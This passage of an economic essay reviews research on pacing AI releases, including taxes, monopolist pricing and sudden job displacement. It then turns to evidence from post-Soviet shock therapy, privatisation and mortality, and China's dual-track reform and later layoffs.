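More fundamentally, *Optimal Gradualism* does not support withholding because Lehr and Restrepo distinguish between taxing a technology and slowing its improvement, and they found no gain from slower improvement in their studies of routine jobs and Chinese imports. A small tax discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money that the government can hand out. Slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. Withholding a model resembles slower progress, since the public loses its most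 valuable uses as well as the barely worthwhile ones. Even the Colombian result is a weak precedent, because a tariff raises revenue for as long as it lasts. In Beraja and Zorzi's economic model, the government also slows automation with a tax, so their result does not support withholding either.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the case for taxing the technology depends on how the government can compensate displaced workers. In the basic version, it can help them only by taxing the technology and sharing the revenue equally among everyone. If it could pay the displaced workers directly, it should do that and leave the technology untaxed. Lehr and Restrepo doubt that governments can identify the right people, and cite an American programme for workers displaced by trade whose payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of earnings lost. With an ordinary income-based safety net, the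 best policy combines more generous support with a temporary tax.

### What a well-meaning monopolist would charge

A company can slow the use of its AI without withholding it, by charging more. Lehr and Restrepo worked out what an AI company should charge if it cares about more than profit in *The Price of Intelligence* (2025). Restrepo sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sets prices for its own AI.

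They start from a standard rule for a monopolist, which says that profit is highest when

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

where P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, a third of the price is markup, so the company charges 50% more than cost. A company with wider aims replaces the 1 with a number M:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

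M = 1 − μ + μD + λS

The weight μ measures how much the company cares about public welfare. A higher μ lowers the price, because a monopolist sells less than would be best for society. D adjusts for who loses wages. It is positive if the AI competes mainly with poorer households and negative if it competes with richer ones. The last term raises the price to protect existing wages. In that term, λ is the weight the company puts on stability, and S measures how exposed workers are. D and S shrink as workers leave the affected job.

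Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do the work of each at half the cost of a person. They also assumed that 4% of workers leave each occupation every year, and set both μ and λ at 0.5 wherever a company has those aims. At that value of μ, a company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. The table gives the resulting markups over cost.

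| What the company cares about | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, total welfare and who gains | 15% for AI replacing low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| All of these | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 20% |

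The profit-seeking company charges less at launch than it does later, because at launch it still has to compete with human workers. The welfare-minded company prices close to cost from the start. Only a concern for stability justifies a high launch price, and that concern fades as people move to other work.

The distribution of income matters surprisingly little. Low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings for AI to reduce, so protecting cashiers' wages is a poorly targeted way to help the poor. The case for high prices also weakens as AI gets cheaper. When Lehr and Restrepo cut AI's cost to 20% of a worker's, the stability-minded company charged almost the same as the profit-seeking one, because the gains from selling more AI keep growing with use while the further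 harm to wages stays limited.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a monopolist should generally refrain from using its market power, except perhaps in the very short run, and that extra taxes on its AI would mostly hurt customers. The apparent conflict with *Optimal Gradualism* arises because the two papers start from different markets. When many suppliers compete, prices are already near cost and a small tax does little damage. A monopolist has already restricted supply, so workers have some protection before any tax. *The Price of Intelligence* also finds that stability matters more as competition increases. Frontier AI has several strong suppliers, so the case for restraint is probably stronger than the monopoly figures suggest. But a company that raised its price alone would lose customers to rivals.

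Public transfers can replace this restraint. In an extension of the model that adds taxes and a safety net, stronger redistribution reduces both D and S, and full redistribution removes them. A company in a country where the government supports displaced workers should therefore concentrate on access.

However, the estimates treat each occupation separately and assume its workers can move into jobs that AI has not affected. A general-purpose model, or a stockpile of several capabilities, could affect many occupations at once, in which case 4% a year may be too optimistic. Lehr and Restrepo also leave out catastrophic risks, so a low price does not justify releasing a dangerous model.

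### When a small improvement displaces everyone

Splitting a release into small steps helps workers only if each step displaces few of them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives a condition under which a small step can displace many. In its model, firms can hire people, run copies of an AI, or combine the two. A firm's output depends on how good its members are at their tasks and on how well they coordinate, which determines how large the firm can usefully grow.

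For each share of humans in a firm, Imas and colleagues calculate the highest output per member the firm could reach at its best size. If the curve of output against human share is concave (bulges upwards), mixed firms do better than a combination of all-human and all-AI firms. The curve is concave when people and AI are good at different tasks, and firms then replace people gradually as the AI improves.

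If the curve is convex, so that it sags in the middle, mixing is inefficient and people work in separate firms from AI. This can happen when whichever side is more productive also coordinates better. Suppose that all-AI firms are already operating. Let A₁ be output per member in the best all-human firm, A₀ the same for the best all-AI firm, w the lowest wage people will accept, and r the cost of running one copy of the AI. Everyone has a job as long as

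A₁/w > A₀/r

and nobody does once the inequality reverses. The AI can improve smoothly for years without costing anyone a job, and then one small improvement makes every human firm uncompetitive.

Imas and colleagues illustrate both cases with an economy of twelve specialists (six coders and six writers) and two coordinators. In one case, a mixed firm steadily reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to none as the AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. In the other, task skill stays at 4 while the AI's coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, and then they all lose them. The same economy can go through both phases, because better coordination can turn the curve from concave to convex.

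Even if a developer released this AI in cautious-looking steps, with versions scoring 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, the last version would still displace everyone. Employment figures from the first three versions would give no warning. Wages might, since in the general version of the sudden case they fall towards the minimum before the jobs disappear.

The model is a theory of where an industry ends up, and Imas and colleagues stress that it is not a forecast. It leaves out the time firms need to reorganise and people need to find other work, so a real collapse would be less abrupt. Payments from winners to losers would change who gains but not save the human firms, and nothing in the model guarantees that these payments would be made. A displaced person is left with whatever they can get outside the industry.

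Other kinds of step might still spread out the losses. The developer would have to limit how much AI each customer could use, and raise the limit no faster than displaced people were finding work. Opening the last version to only a few firms at first would not be enough, because those firms could run as many copies as they liked and take over the whole market.

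## Output, jobs and deaths after rapid reform in the former Soviet bloc

If an economy can lose old jobs faster than it creates new ones, countries that reformed quickly should have suffered more than countries that reformed slowly. The former Soviet bloc provides a rough test of this because its countries reformed at very different speeds. Output fell in all of them, and life expectancy fell in several.

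### Fast and slow reformers compared

| Country | Pace of reform | Fall in official GDP | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Fast, but slow to privatise large firms | 14% over two years | Up almost one year, 1991–94 |
| Russia | Fast, including mass privatisation | About 40% by 1998 | Down nearly five years, 1991–94 |
| Ukraine | Slow | 58% over six years | Down about three years, 1990–95 |
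| Belarus | Slow, then partly reversed | About 35% by 1995 | Down about two and a half years, 1990–95 |
| Uzbekistan | Slow | 18% by 1995 | Down slightly, on poor records |

Speed alone cannot explain these figures. Poland and Russia both freed most prices overnight, yet Poland had a short recession and Russia a long one. Ukraine and Uzbekistan both moved slowly, yet Ukraine's output fell three times as far as Uzbekistan's. The life expectancy figures for Russia and Poland are from *Economic Genocide in the Post-Communist Countries* (Gugushvili, 2015), which reproduces them from a 2007 draft of a study of privatisation. Belarus is a difficult case for anyone who blames shock therapy for the deaths. The mortality crisis was especially severe in both Belarus and European Russia, according to *Intergenerational Mobility in Relative Educational Attainment and Health-Related Behaviours*, which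 draws on surveys in the two countries.

Official GDP overstates the losses, since many people moved into work that statisticians did not record. By one estimate that allows for unrecorded work, output across the former Soviet Union still fell 35% between 1989 and 1994.

The countries also differed in how the losses affected workers. Polish unemployment climbed to about 16% by the end of 1993. In Russia, where output fell much further, unemployment was still below 10% in 1995, because firms kept people on at lower real wages, cut their hours or paid them months late. Unemployment alone is therefore a misleading measure of how harsh the two reforms were, since Poland had more of it but a smaller fall in output and no rise in deaths.

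Soviet output was already falling before the rapid reforms of 1992. Shleifer and Vishny (1991) blamed the state for loosening its enforcement of the plan from 1988 while keeping prices far too low. Firms that no longer feared the planners refused to produce and trade at those prices, and Russian farmers would not sell their meat. Comparisons that start in 1989 therefore wrongly attribute part of this earlier decline to the 1992 reforms.

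### How broken supply chains cut output

Output fell after central planning ended, although many economists had expected it to rise because planned economies wasted so much. Blanchard and Kremer offered one explanation in *Disorganization* (1997). (Blanchard also co-wrote the speed-limit model described earlier.) Under planning, a firm often had only one supplier for each part and one customer for what it made. Once the planners could no longer force deliveries, each pair of firms had to agree on a price, and if one pair failed to agree, the whole chain could stop.

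Suppose a tractor worth $1,000 goes through five sales on its way from raw iron to the final buyer. Courts are weak, so no factory can rely on a contract signed in advance. Each has to finish its part before it bargains with the next, and a half-built tractor is worth nothing to anyone else. If the two sides always split what is at stake, the last seller gets $500, the one before gets $250, and after five bargains only about $31 is left to pay for the iron. In general, production continues only if

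c < (1/2)ⁿ

where n is the number of bargains and c is what the iron supplier could earn elsewhere, as a share of the finished tractor's value. A supplier who finds a use for the iron worth $32 will take it, and the economy loses $1,000 of tractor to gain $32 of something else. In a chain with two bargains, the supplier would leave only for more than $250. Complicated goods are therefore the most fragile, and a mediocre new opportunity is enough to stop them being made.

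Blanchard and Kremer showed that output can also collapse when contracts work but firms do not know one another's alternatives. In their second example, a state factory needs four inputs and offers every supplier the same price. Each supplier has an alternative worth between nothing and a maximum that rises gradually as the private sector develops. When that maximum equals the input's value to the factory, total output is highest if all four keep supplying. But to protect its profit, the factory offers only 80% of that value. The chance that all four accept is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and expected output across the whole economy falls to 75% of its old level. It does not recover until the best alternatives are worth about twice the inputs' value to the factory.

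Their third example concerns workers who are productive only if all of them stay. Each has a very small chance of finding better work elsewhere and decides whether to leave without knowing what the others will do. With two workers, expected output per head is 92% of the best possible. With three it is 21%, because everyone fears that someone else will leave and wants to go first. If workers can see what their colleagues have decided before deciding themselves, output stays at 97% even with three. This is one of the better arguments for moving in steps, since an orderly sequence lets people see that others have stayed.

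To test the theory, Blanchard and Kremer collected output figures for 159 goods in nine countries, seven of them formerly Soviet, mostly for 1992 to 1994. They scored each industry's complexity as

1 − Σφ²

where each φ is one input's share of the total. An industry with a single input scores 0, and one that uses many inputs equally scores close to 1. Bread scored 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94. Output of the average good fell by 46%, and more complex goods did worse. A typical step up in complexity (one standard deviation) went with a further fall of about 3%, or of 5 to 8% if one ignores the fact that durable goods always suffer more in recessions. *Extending the economics of disorganization* repeats the exercise for Ukraine and Kazakhstan, with the same result for domestic supply chains.

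These effects are small compared with an average fall of 46%. But the complexity score is crude (it ranks logging above railway equipment), and random errors in such a score usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

Surveys of firms show that shortages fell in both Poland and Russia after prices were freed, so at least this part of the disorder was worse before the big bang than after it. In Poland, 62% of firms said in October 1989 that shortages of supplies or staff were limiting their production, compared with 37% in January 1990, the month of the big bang, and 10% by April. In Russia, 82% of industrial firms complained of missing materials in 1991, 46% in 1992 and 23% in 1993. By 1993 Russian firms complained much more about money and weak demand. In Kyrgyzstan, however, shortages were still the main problem for 57% of food processors a year after the government freed prices.

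Blanchard and Kremer thought their model gave a limited theoretical case for gradualism. If new private opportunities are good enough to lure suppliers away but still worse than the old firms, a government can prevent a needless collapse by promising to subsidize the old firms for a while. They still advised against such subsidies, because subsidies remove the pressure to improve, raise taxes on new firms and are hard to end. By 1997, the promise would not have helped most of the former Soviet Union anyway, because the old networks had already gone.

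Most of this applies poorly to an AI release in a country with working courts and several suppliers for most things. The exception is the effect of expectations. Blanchard and Kremer argued that once people expect a firm to disappear, they stop valuing its goodwill, and output falls before any better firm exists. A publicly known stockpile of AI capabilities could have the same effect. For example, a translation agency's staff and suppliers might leave months before a release that they expect to put the agency out of business, so withholding the capabilities would not fully protect it in the meantime.

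### Speed or starting conditions

By the mid-1990s economists had enough data to compare countries statistically, typically with regressions, which estimate how much one factor matters while holding others constant. The early results supported rapid reform, because countries that had freed more of their economies had lost less output and recovered sooner.

Popov (2000), in *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism*, argued that this pattern came from comparing two groups of countries with different histories. Eastern European countries had reformed more and lost less output than former Soviet ones, but he found no link between reform and output within each group. By 1995 the Baltic states had liberalised much more than Uzbekistan, scoring between 2.4 and 2.9 on a liberalisation index, compared with Uzbekistan's 1.1. Yet their output had fallen by 36 to 60%, compared with 18% in Uzbekistan. Vietnam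 freed most prices and made its currency convertible in 1989, before Poland did, and had no recession. China reformed gradually and also avoided a recession, but it started out much poorer and more rural than Russia.

Popov attributed the differences in output to planning, which had left some countries with far more industry that could not survive in a market, such as arms factories and plants built to serve distant Soviet republics. Capital and workers could not move out of these industries as fast as the industries shrank. Across 28 countries, such starting conditions explained over 60% of the differences in output. Adding inflation and the strength of state institutions raised this to over 85%, and the effect of liberalisation was no longer statistically significant.

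A formula from the physicists Challet, Solomon and Yaari (2018), in *The universal shape of economic recession and recovery after a shock*, shows how much starting conditions could matter. They treat an economy after a shock as two parts, one growing and one shrinking:

W(t) = W₀[f·e^(gt) + (1 − f)·e^(−dt)]

Here W₀ is output at the start, f is the share of the economy that grows at the start, g is its growth rate and d is the rate at which the rest declines. Suppose the growing part expands by 6% a year and the rest shrinks by 20% a year. If the growing part starts as half the economy, output falls by 17% and begins to recover after about five years. If it starts as only a fifth, output falls by 56% over nearly ten years. Two countries with the same policies could therefore have recessions about as different as Poland's and Ukraine's. When Challet and colleagues fitted the formula to real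 GDP figures, the slow reformers Belarus and Uzbekistan looked much like Lithuania and Latvia.

Other economists read the record differently. *The Evolution of Output in Transition Economies* (Berg, Borensztein, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 1999) studied 26 countries and allowed reform to have separate effects on private and state firms, since a reform that forces state firms to close in its first year may let private firms grow in its third. It concluded that structural reforms explained more of the differences between countries than starting conditions did, though the results depended somewhat on how the model was set up. Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016) reviewed twenty-five years of reform for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, and concluded that countries that reformed quickly and extensively had ended up with higher growth and more political freedom.

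The studies disagree partly because they try to explain different periods. Popov mainly explained how far output fell, and he accepted that liberalisation might pay off during the recovery. Berg and colleagues also explained when each recovery began, and Havrylyshyn and his co-authors studied a period that was mostly recovery. A fast reformer could lose as much output at first as a slow one and still be richer twenty years later. But most of the successful fast reformers were close to Western Europe and joined the European Union in 2004, and no regression on two dozen countries can cleanly separate the benefits of fast reform from those of having Germany or Finland as a neighbour.

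Falling output could also slow reform, because a government facing a deep recession may put off further reform. Slow reform and falling output would then go together even if slowness did no harm. This possibility weakens the early case for speed more than it weakens Popov's.

Researchers also disagreed about privatisation, getting opposite results from similar data. Godoy and Stiglitz (2006), in *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries*, argued that earlier work had confused how fast a country privatised with how much it eventually privatised. Once they separated the two, faster privatisation was associated with slower growth, and good legal institutions with faster growth. Liberalisation and the other policies that had looked important in the 1990s had at most a marginal benefit. Bennett, Estrin and Urga (2005), in *Methods of Privatization and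 Economic Growth in Transition Economies*, found that in 23 countries from 1990 to 2003, growth sped up after mass privatisation but not after any other method. They suggested that mass privatisation worked because it quickly cut the ties between firms and the state.

The literature as a whole is also divided. Of more than 300 published estimates of how reform affected growth, about a third show a clear benefit, a third clear harm, and the rest neither. Studies that take account of institutions and starting conditions are less likely to find a benefit. A larger set of more than 3,000 estimates suggests that inflation and armed conflict were the strongest causes of the falls in output, and that reform had a small positive effect. In *The holy trinity of transition* (2022), Popov still attributed the size of the decline mostly to starting conditions, weakened states and the quality of economic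 policy.

The speed of reform as a whole probably had a modest effect on how far output fell, and economists do not know whether faster reform made the fall larger or smaller. People who cite the Soviet collapse as proof that sudden change wrecks economies are relying on Russia and leaving out Poland, but Poland does not prove that speed is safe either.

### Did mass privatisation kill people?

The most serious charge against fast reform is that it caused many deaths. Estimates vary widely and depend heavily on how many people one thinks would have died otherwise. One estimate is 7 million premature deaths in the post-Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, 4 million of them in Russia, while the United Nations counted about 3 million in the early 1990s. Men of working age were the worst affected, and many died of heart disease, accidents or violence.

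*Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, *The Lancet*, 2009) blamed the crisis on the speed at which governments had given away state firms. The study compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It counted a country as a mass privatiser if at least a quarter of its large state firms were transferred through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. It controlled separately for freer prices, freer trade, income and war, so the result applies only to privatisation and is not evidence against freeing prices quickly.

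They found that mass privatisation raised death rates among these men by 12.8% (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). Male unemployment rose by 56% after mass privatisation, and they thought this might explain the increase in deaths. The effect on death rates was too small to distinguish from zero where more than 45% of the population belonged to at least one social organisation, such as a church or trade union.

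Two groups of economists reanalysed the data and rejected the finding. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, noted that the original paper showed the effect only in the former Soviet Union and not in Central and Eastern Europe. The Czech Republic, for instance, handed out vouchers at about the same time as Russia, and its life expectancy rose. For the former Soviet Union, they recoded the measure of mass privatisation, which they said did not match its published definition. They also allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths and gave each country its own long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these three changes greatly weakened the result, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and separate trends, privatisation appeared to save lives.

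Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, also objected to the data and the timing. In their main example, as reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL, Russia's mass privatisation programme began only in late 1992, so it could not have caused deaths for most of that year and could have had only a weak effect in 1993. Yet Russian deaths were already rising in 1992 and rose most steeply in 1993.

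In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?–Authors' reply* (2010), Stuckler and his co-authors accused both groups of "data torture", meaning altering the analysis until the unwelcome result went away, and of relying on assumptions that made no biological sense. They also complained that authors on both letters had received money from organisations that supported privatisation. Stuckler told RFE/RL that the original paper had claimed only an association. Earle called this disingenuous, and he was right on that point, because the paper had described mass privatisation as a "crucial determinant" of the differences in mortality.

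The timing objection is strong if the deaths came through unemployment, because a firm has to change hands and lay off workers, who must then be out of work for some time before their health suffers. It is weaker if the deaths came through drinking, suicide or violence, which can kill within weeks of a shock. Because the data cover only fourteen years, the separate trends can absorb a real effect as well as a false one. Even so, a finding that disappears after two reasonable changes is a poor basis for policy.

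Of the proposed links between privatisation and deaths, job loss has the weakest support. Earle and Gehlbach's *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), a longer critique of the study whose main title it shares, found little evidence that privatisation had raised unemployment, and no sign that Russian regions which privatised more had more deaths in the early 1990s. A World Bank blog post, *The dubious link between privatization and mortality*, noted that privatised firms typically kept or expanded their workforces. Poland's high unemployment and rising life expectancy are also hard to reconcile with this explanation.

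Stuckler and his colleagues also considered other routes, such as the loss of clinics run by state firms. But the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had advised the Polish and Russian governments on reform, pointed out in *Call for future studies is not the same as robust evidence* that the *Lancet* paper had only suggested that others look into this. Gerry (2012), in *The journals are full of great studies*, argued again that the finding failed when the data were modelled properly, and Stuckler, King and McKee (2012), in *The disappearing health effects of rapid privatisation*, asked in their subtitle whether this was "statistical obscurantism".

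### Twenty Russian company towns

National figures were unlikely to settle this, because countries differ in too many ways. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) instead compared towns within Russia. Several of the original *Lancet* authors worked on it. Soviet planners had built more than a thousand new towns, many of them around a single plant that provided a large share of the jobs as well as housing and clinics, so a change in the plant's ownership affected the whole town.

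The researchers picked ten towns where the main firm had privatised at least 90% of its shares within two years, and matched each to a town where the main firm had privatised less than half in any two years. The towns in each pair were similar in 1991 in size, death rate, pollution, number of doctors and several other respects. Between November 2014 and March 2015, interviewers went door to door and asked people about their parents, siblings and partners, including whether and when they had died. They collected usable records on 12,086 men aged 20 to 69 in 1992, of whom 1,190 had died by the end of 1998.

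Over seven years, 10.6% of the men in the fast towns died, compared with 9.3% in the slow towns, or about 14 more deaths per 1,000 men. After adjusting for age, education and occupation, Azarova and colleagues estimated that men's death rate was 17% higher in the fast towns. Adjusting for drinking, smoking, poverty and marriage as well reduced this to 13%, and counting from the year each firm was actually privatised raised it to 21%. The figures for women were similar but mostly too uncertain to rely on, because far fewer women had died.

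Two checks make the result more convincing than the cross-country one. Mortality did not differ between the two groups of towns from 1985 to 1991, before privatisation. It also did not differ between the two groups' relatives who had spent most of the 1990s elsewhere. If fast towns had simply been unhealthier places, or had unhealthier families, one of these checks should have shown a difference.

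Between 1999 and 2006, men in the fast towns were still dying at an 18% higher rate than men in the slow towns. This matters for the choice between sudden change and steps because, if slow privatisation had only postponed the same deaths, the slow towns should have caught up. However, a firm that sold less than half its shares in any two years might have stayed partly state-owned for a long time, so some of the benefit may have come from privatising less rather than more slowly.

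The study has limits that more interviews would not fix. Privatisation varied between towns, so in one sense the sample is only twenty towns, and when the researchers allowed for this, the confidence interval for the main estimate ran from 1% to 36%. People had to remember how much a relative drank two decades earlier. Families that moved away are missing, and the towns do not represent Russia or the whole bloc. Still, this is the best evidence that speed itself caused deaths, and it comes from places where one employer provided almost everything. A town that depends on a single call centre might be similarly exposed to an AI release, while a large city with many kinds of employer would be much less exposed.

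### The end of the anti-alcohol campaign

Alcohol played a part in a large share of the deaths. In 1985, shortly before the reforms, Mikhail Gorbachev's government cut the production of vodka, raised its price and restricted where and when people could buy it. Deaths fell quickly, but the campaign was unpopular and expensive for the treasury, and it had largely collapsed by 1988.

Russian deaths rose by about 40% between 1990 and 1994, mainly among working-age men and from causes related to alcohol. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013) compiled yearly figures for Russian regions from 1978 to 2000 and concluded that the end of the anti-alcohol campaign accounted for a large share of the increase. Some heavy drinkers who would have died in the late 1980s had survived a few years longer, and when cheap alcohol came back they died along with those who would have died then anyway. Comparing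 the early 1990s with the unusually healthy late 1980s therefore exaggerates how bad the crisis was.

This explanation fits the geographic pattern of deaths better than shock therapy does. The campaign covered the whole Soviet Union, including Belarus and Ukraine, which reformed slowly and still lost years of life expectancy, but not Poland, which reformed fast and lost none. It cannot be the full explanation, because alcohol also became much cheaper relative to other goods between 1990 and 1994, and the reforms may have contributed to that. Some men surely drank more because they had lost their jobs or savings.

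But the campaign cannot easily explain the difference between the company towns, because both groups of towns had lived through it and had the same death rates until 1991. The two findings could both be true if the return of cheap alcohol caused much of the rise in deaths across Russia and fast privatisation made it worse in towns that depended on one firm.

All twenty towns went through the same price liberalisation in January 1992 and the same inflation afterwards, so comparing them cannot measure the effect of either. This evidence therefore does not show that Russia would have saved lives by freeing its prices slowly.

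## China's two-track reform and its later mass layoffs

Russia freed most of its prices in a single day, so evidence about slower reform has to come from elsewhere. China reformed more gradually, though its record only shows how that worked in China. Chinese output grew by about 9% a year between 1978 and 2000. For most of that time the government let markets grow alongside the central plan, and state firms laid off hardly anyone. But in the late 1990s those firms laid off millions of workers within a few years.

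### How two prices could protect everyone

In a simple example, a state mine delivers 100 tonnes of coal a month to a steel mill at a planned price of 1 a tonne. The government keeps this quota but lets the mine sell any extra coal to anyone, and the market price settles at 3. Every tonne is worth at least 3 to the mill. The mine can dig 20 extra tonnes a month at a cost of 2 each, and a private brickworks outside the plan would pay up to 4 a tonne for them. The table shows what each party gains or loses a month compared with the old plan.

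| | Two tracks | One free price |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | +20 | +220 |
| Steel mill | 0 | −200 |
| Brickworks | +20 | +20 |
| Total | +40 | +40 |

The economy gains 40 either way. But if the government frees the price at once, the mill pays 300 for coal that used to cost it 100, and the extra 200 goes to the mine. With two tracks, the mill still pays the mine 100 for the quota, and any gains from extra sales come on top of that, so nobody with rights or duties under the plan ends up worse off.

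The quota doesn't discourage the mine from expanding, either. If the mine digs q tonnes at a total cost of C(q), its profit is

1 × 100 + 3 × (q − 100) − C(q)

An extra tonne sells for 3 whatever the size of the quota, so the mine has the same reason to dig it as it would without a plan. The quota only determines how much money the mine loses to the mill, 100 × (3 − 1) = 200 a month. A government could instead free the price and pay the mill 200 out of taxes, but it would first have to work out who was losing and how much. *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) points out that the old plan already contained this information, and that the officials who had enforced it could keep doing so.

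Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, proved the general result, and they developed it further in *Reform without Losers* (2000). A two-track reform can make some people better off and nobody worse off, and it can also be fully efficient. For full efficiency, people must be free to trade their way out of a bad plan. If one of the mill's furnaces gets only 2 of value from a tonne, the mill should be able to resell that tonne for 3. A mine with high costs should be able to buy coal from a cheaper mine to fill its quota. (Officials with access to quota goods could also resell them, and many did.)

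The result holds only under two conditions. The original plan must be feasible, because a promise of 100 tonnes protects nobody if the mine can dig only 90. The state must also keep enforcing the old quotas, which is hard because the mine earns an extra 2 on every tonne it diverts to the market. If it diverts 30 tonnes, it gains 60, and the mill has to pay 60 more or do without. By Shleifer and Vishny's account, something like this happened in the Soviet Union after 1988. Qian argues that China needed a strong state to carry out a reform with no losers, although people usually think of a strong state as necessary for pushing through an unpopular reform.

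Che and Facchini (2007) showed in *Dual track reforms* that two-track reform can waste resources or create losers after all if the government's control was incomplete to begin with, because firms then use their contracts to profit from the two prices. The method is safest where the government had fixed both the price and the quantity, as Chinese planners had for coal.

The protection also lasts only as long as the quotas do. If the government halves the mill's quota, the mill loses 100 a month. *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System* similarly finds that when households can resell goods, raising planned prices or cutting planned quantities tends to hurt state employees and help everyone else.

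### Growing around the plan

China mostly avoided sudden cuts by holding quotas roughly steady while the market grew. Farmers with a grain quota also had the right to buy a fixed amount of fertiliser at the planned price. According to Qian, the state bought 47.8 million tonnes of grain in 1978 and 50.5 million in 1988. Over that decade the harvest grew from 304.8 to 394.1 million tonnes, so farmers could keep or sell nearly all of the increase.

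Industry followed, and coal production outside the plan more than doubled, from 293 million tonnes in 1981 to 628 million in 1989, with much of it coming from small rural mines. Planned coal deliveries also rose, from 329 to 427 million tonnes, mainly because the state opened new mines. The plan's share of steel fell from 52% in 1981 to 30% in 1990, but large state firms produced most of the extra steel.

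Some of China's reforms were fast. Most of the countryside switched to household farming within a few years. Woo (1999) argued in *The Real Reasons for China's Growth* that China grew fastest where its reforms were radical, and he counted household farming among them. A farming family could respond almost at once because it depended on far fewer other people than a tractor factory did. So the size of a step may matter less than whether the people affected can act on it without waiting for others. But the speed did leave a weakness. In many places, village officials redistributed the land every few years, which gave farmers less reason to dig wells or drains.

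Townships and villages also ran their own firms, called township and village enterprises. By 1993 there were 1.5 million of them, with 52 million workers. Qian thinks local government ownership protected these firms in a country where courts did not protect private property and political campaigns had targeted private business three times in the 1980s. The central government had a reason to leave them alone, because their profits paid for roads, irrigation and public order. In 1992 about 40% of their after-tax profits went to local public spending, and they reinvested most of the rest. But Woo saw them as a poor substitute for the private firms that Chinese law still restricted, and many did later become private.

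New jobs outside the state sector appeared long before the old state jobs went. Qian's figures show employment in firms outside the state sector rising from 48.9 million in 1978 to about 205 million in 1994. The state also used two tracks for its own workers, hiring most new staff on contracts from 1980 but letting existing staff keep their permanent posts. The number of permanent state employees rose from 74.5 million in 1978 to 83.6 million in 1994.

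### The big bang that China called off

China's leaders did not follow this path steadily. According to Isabella Weber's *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), in 1986 and again in 1988 they prepared to free the most important prices quickly, then drew back.

Economists who wanted a big bang thought that having two prices for the same good caused confusion and corruption, and that the old system could return as long as planners controlled key prices. They expected prices to jump once and then settle if the government kept credit and spending tight. Their opponents replied that state firms could neither sack workers nor go bankrupt. If coal became more expensive, they argued, these firms would pass the cost on to their customers instead of using less coal or closing. Consumer prices would rise, wages would follow, and inflation would continue. This argument persuaded the premier, Zhao Ziyang,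 to withdraw his plan in 1986.

Two years later Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, called for a big bang himself. News of the plan set off a panic in the summer of 1988. People withdrew their savings and bought up goods before they became more expensive, and consumer prices rose by nearly 19% over the year. The government abandoned the plan and brought back tighter controls. Anger over inflation contributed to the protests of 1989.

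Weber blames the inflation on the attempt at shock therapy and thinks a completed big bang "would have been catastrophic" in 1986 or 1988. Supporters of rapid reform blamed loose money instead. They argued that the government had let demand grow too fast and would have had trouble with or without the price reform.

The panic supports Weber to some extent, because people were reacting largely to price rises they expected, so announcing a reform can do damage before the reform itself does. But the panic does not show how a completed reform would have ended. Vietnam is also a difficult case for Weber. By Woo's account, gradual reform there failed to control inflation between 1985 and 1988, and inflation ended and growth sped up only after the big bang of 1989, which came with a devaluation and tight credit. Weber answers that planning had reached southern Vietnam only in 1976 and never fully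 took hold, and that China has since grown faster. The first answer is reasonable, but Vietnam combined its big bang with tight credit, which supporters of rapid reform said China had lacked, so the comparison favours their explanation more than Weber's.

China freed most of the remaining controlled prices in 1992 and 1993, including those of grain, steel, coal and oil. Inflation rose again but came nowhere near Russia's. By then, most trade already took place at market prices. If the steel mill in the example had grown until it bought 900 tonnes at the market price of 3 and only 100 at the quota price of 1, losing the quota would raise its coal bill by about 7%, from 2,800 to 3,000, whereas in the original example the bill triples. Weber compares the late reform to climbing down a mountain and then jumping off a low rock at the foot.

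### The layoffs of the late 1990s

State employment kept growing until 1996. By then, *Economic restructuring and retirement in urban China* (Giles, 2009) reports, competition from firms outside the state sector had made state firms' losses unsustainable and endangered the banks that kept lending to them. The market track had not harmed state workers in the 1980s, but it helped to ruin their employers in the 1990s because the two-track system protected state firms' supplies but not their sales. A new mill that paid the market price of 3 for coal could still undercut an old mill that paid the plan price of 1, if its other costs were low enough.

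The government began to privatise small and medium-sized state firms in 1994 and large ones after 1997. Estimates of how many state workers lost their jobs in the four years to 2001 range from 15 to 27 million.

The best evidence on what happened to the laid-off workers comes from a survey of five large cities at the end of 2001. *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* (Giles, Park and Cai, 2006) uses this survey because official unemployment figures counted only people who had registered for benefits. Unemployment had reached double figures in all five cities, and the share of people working or looking for work had fallen by 8.9%. Older workers and women suffered most. The working-paper version adds that health benefits fell sharply and that public assistance reached few of the people who left jobs, most of whom relied on help from others in their household.

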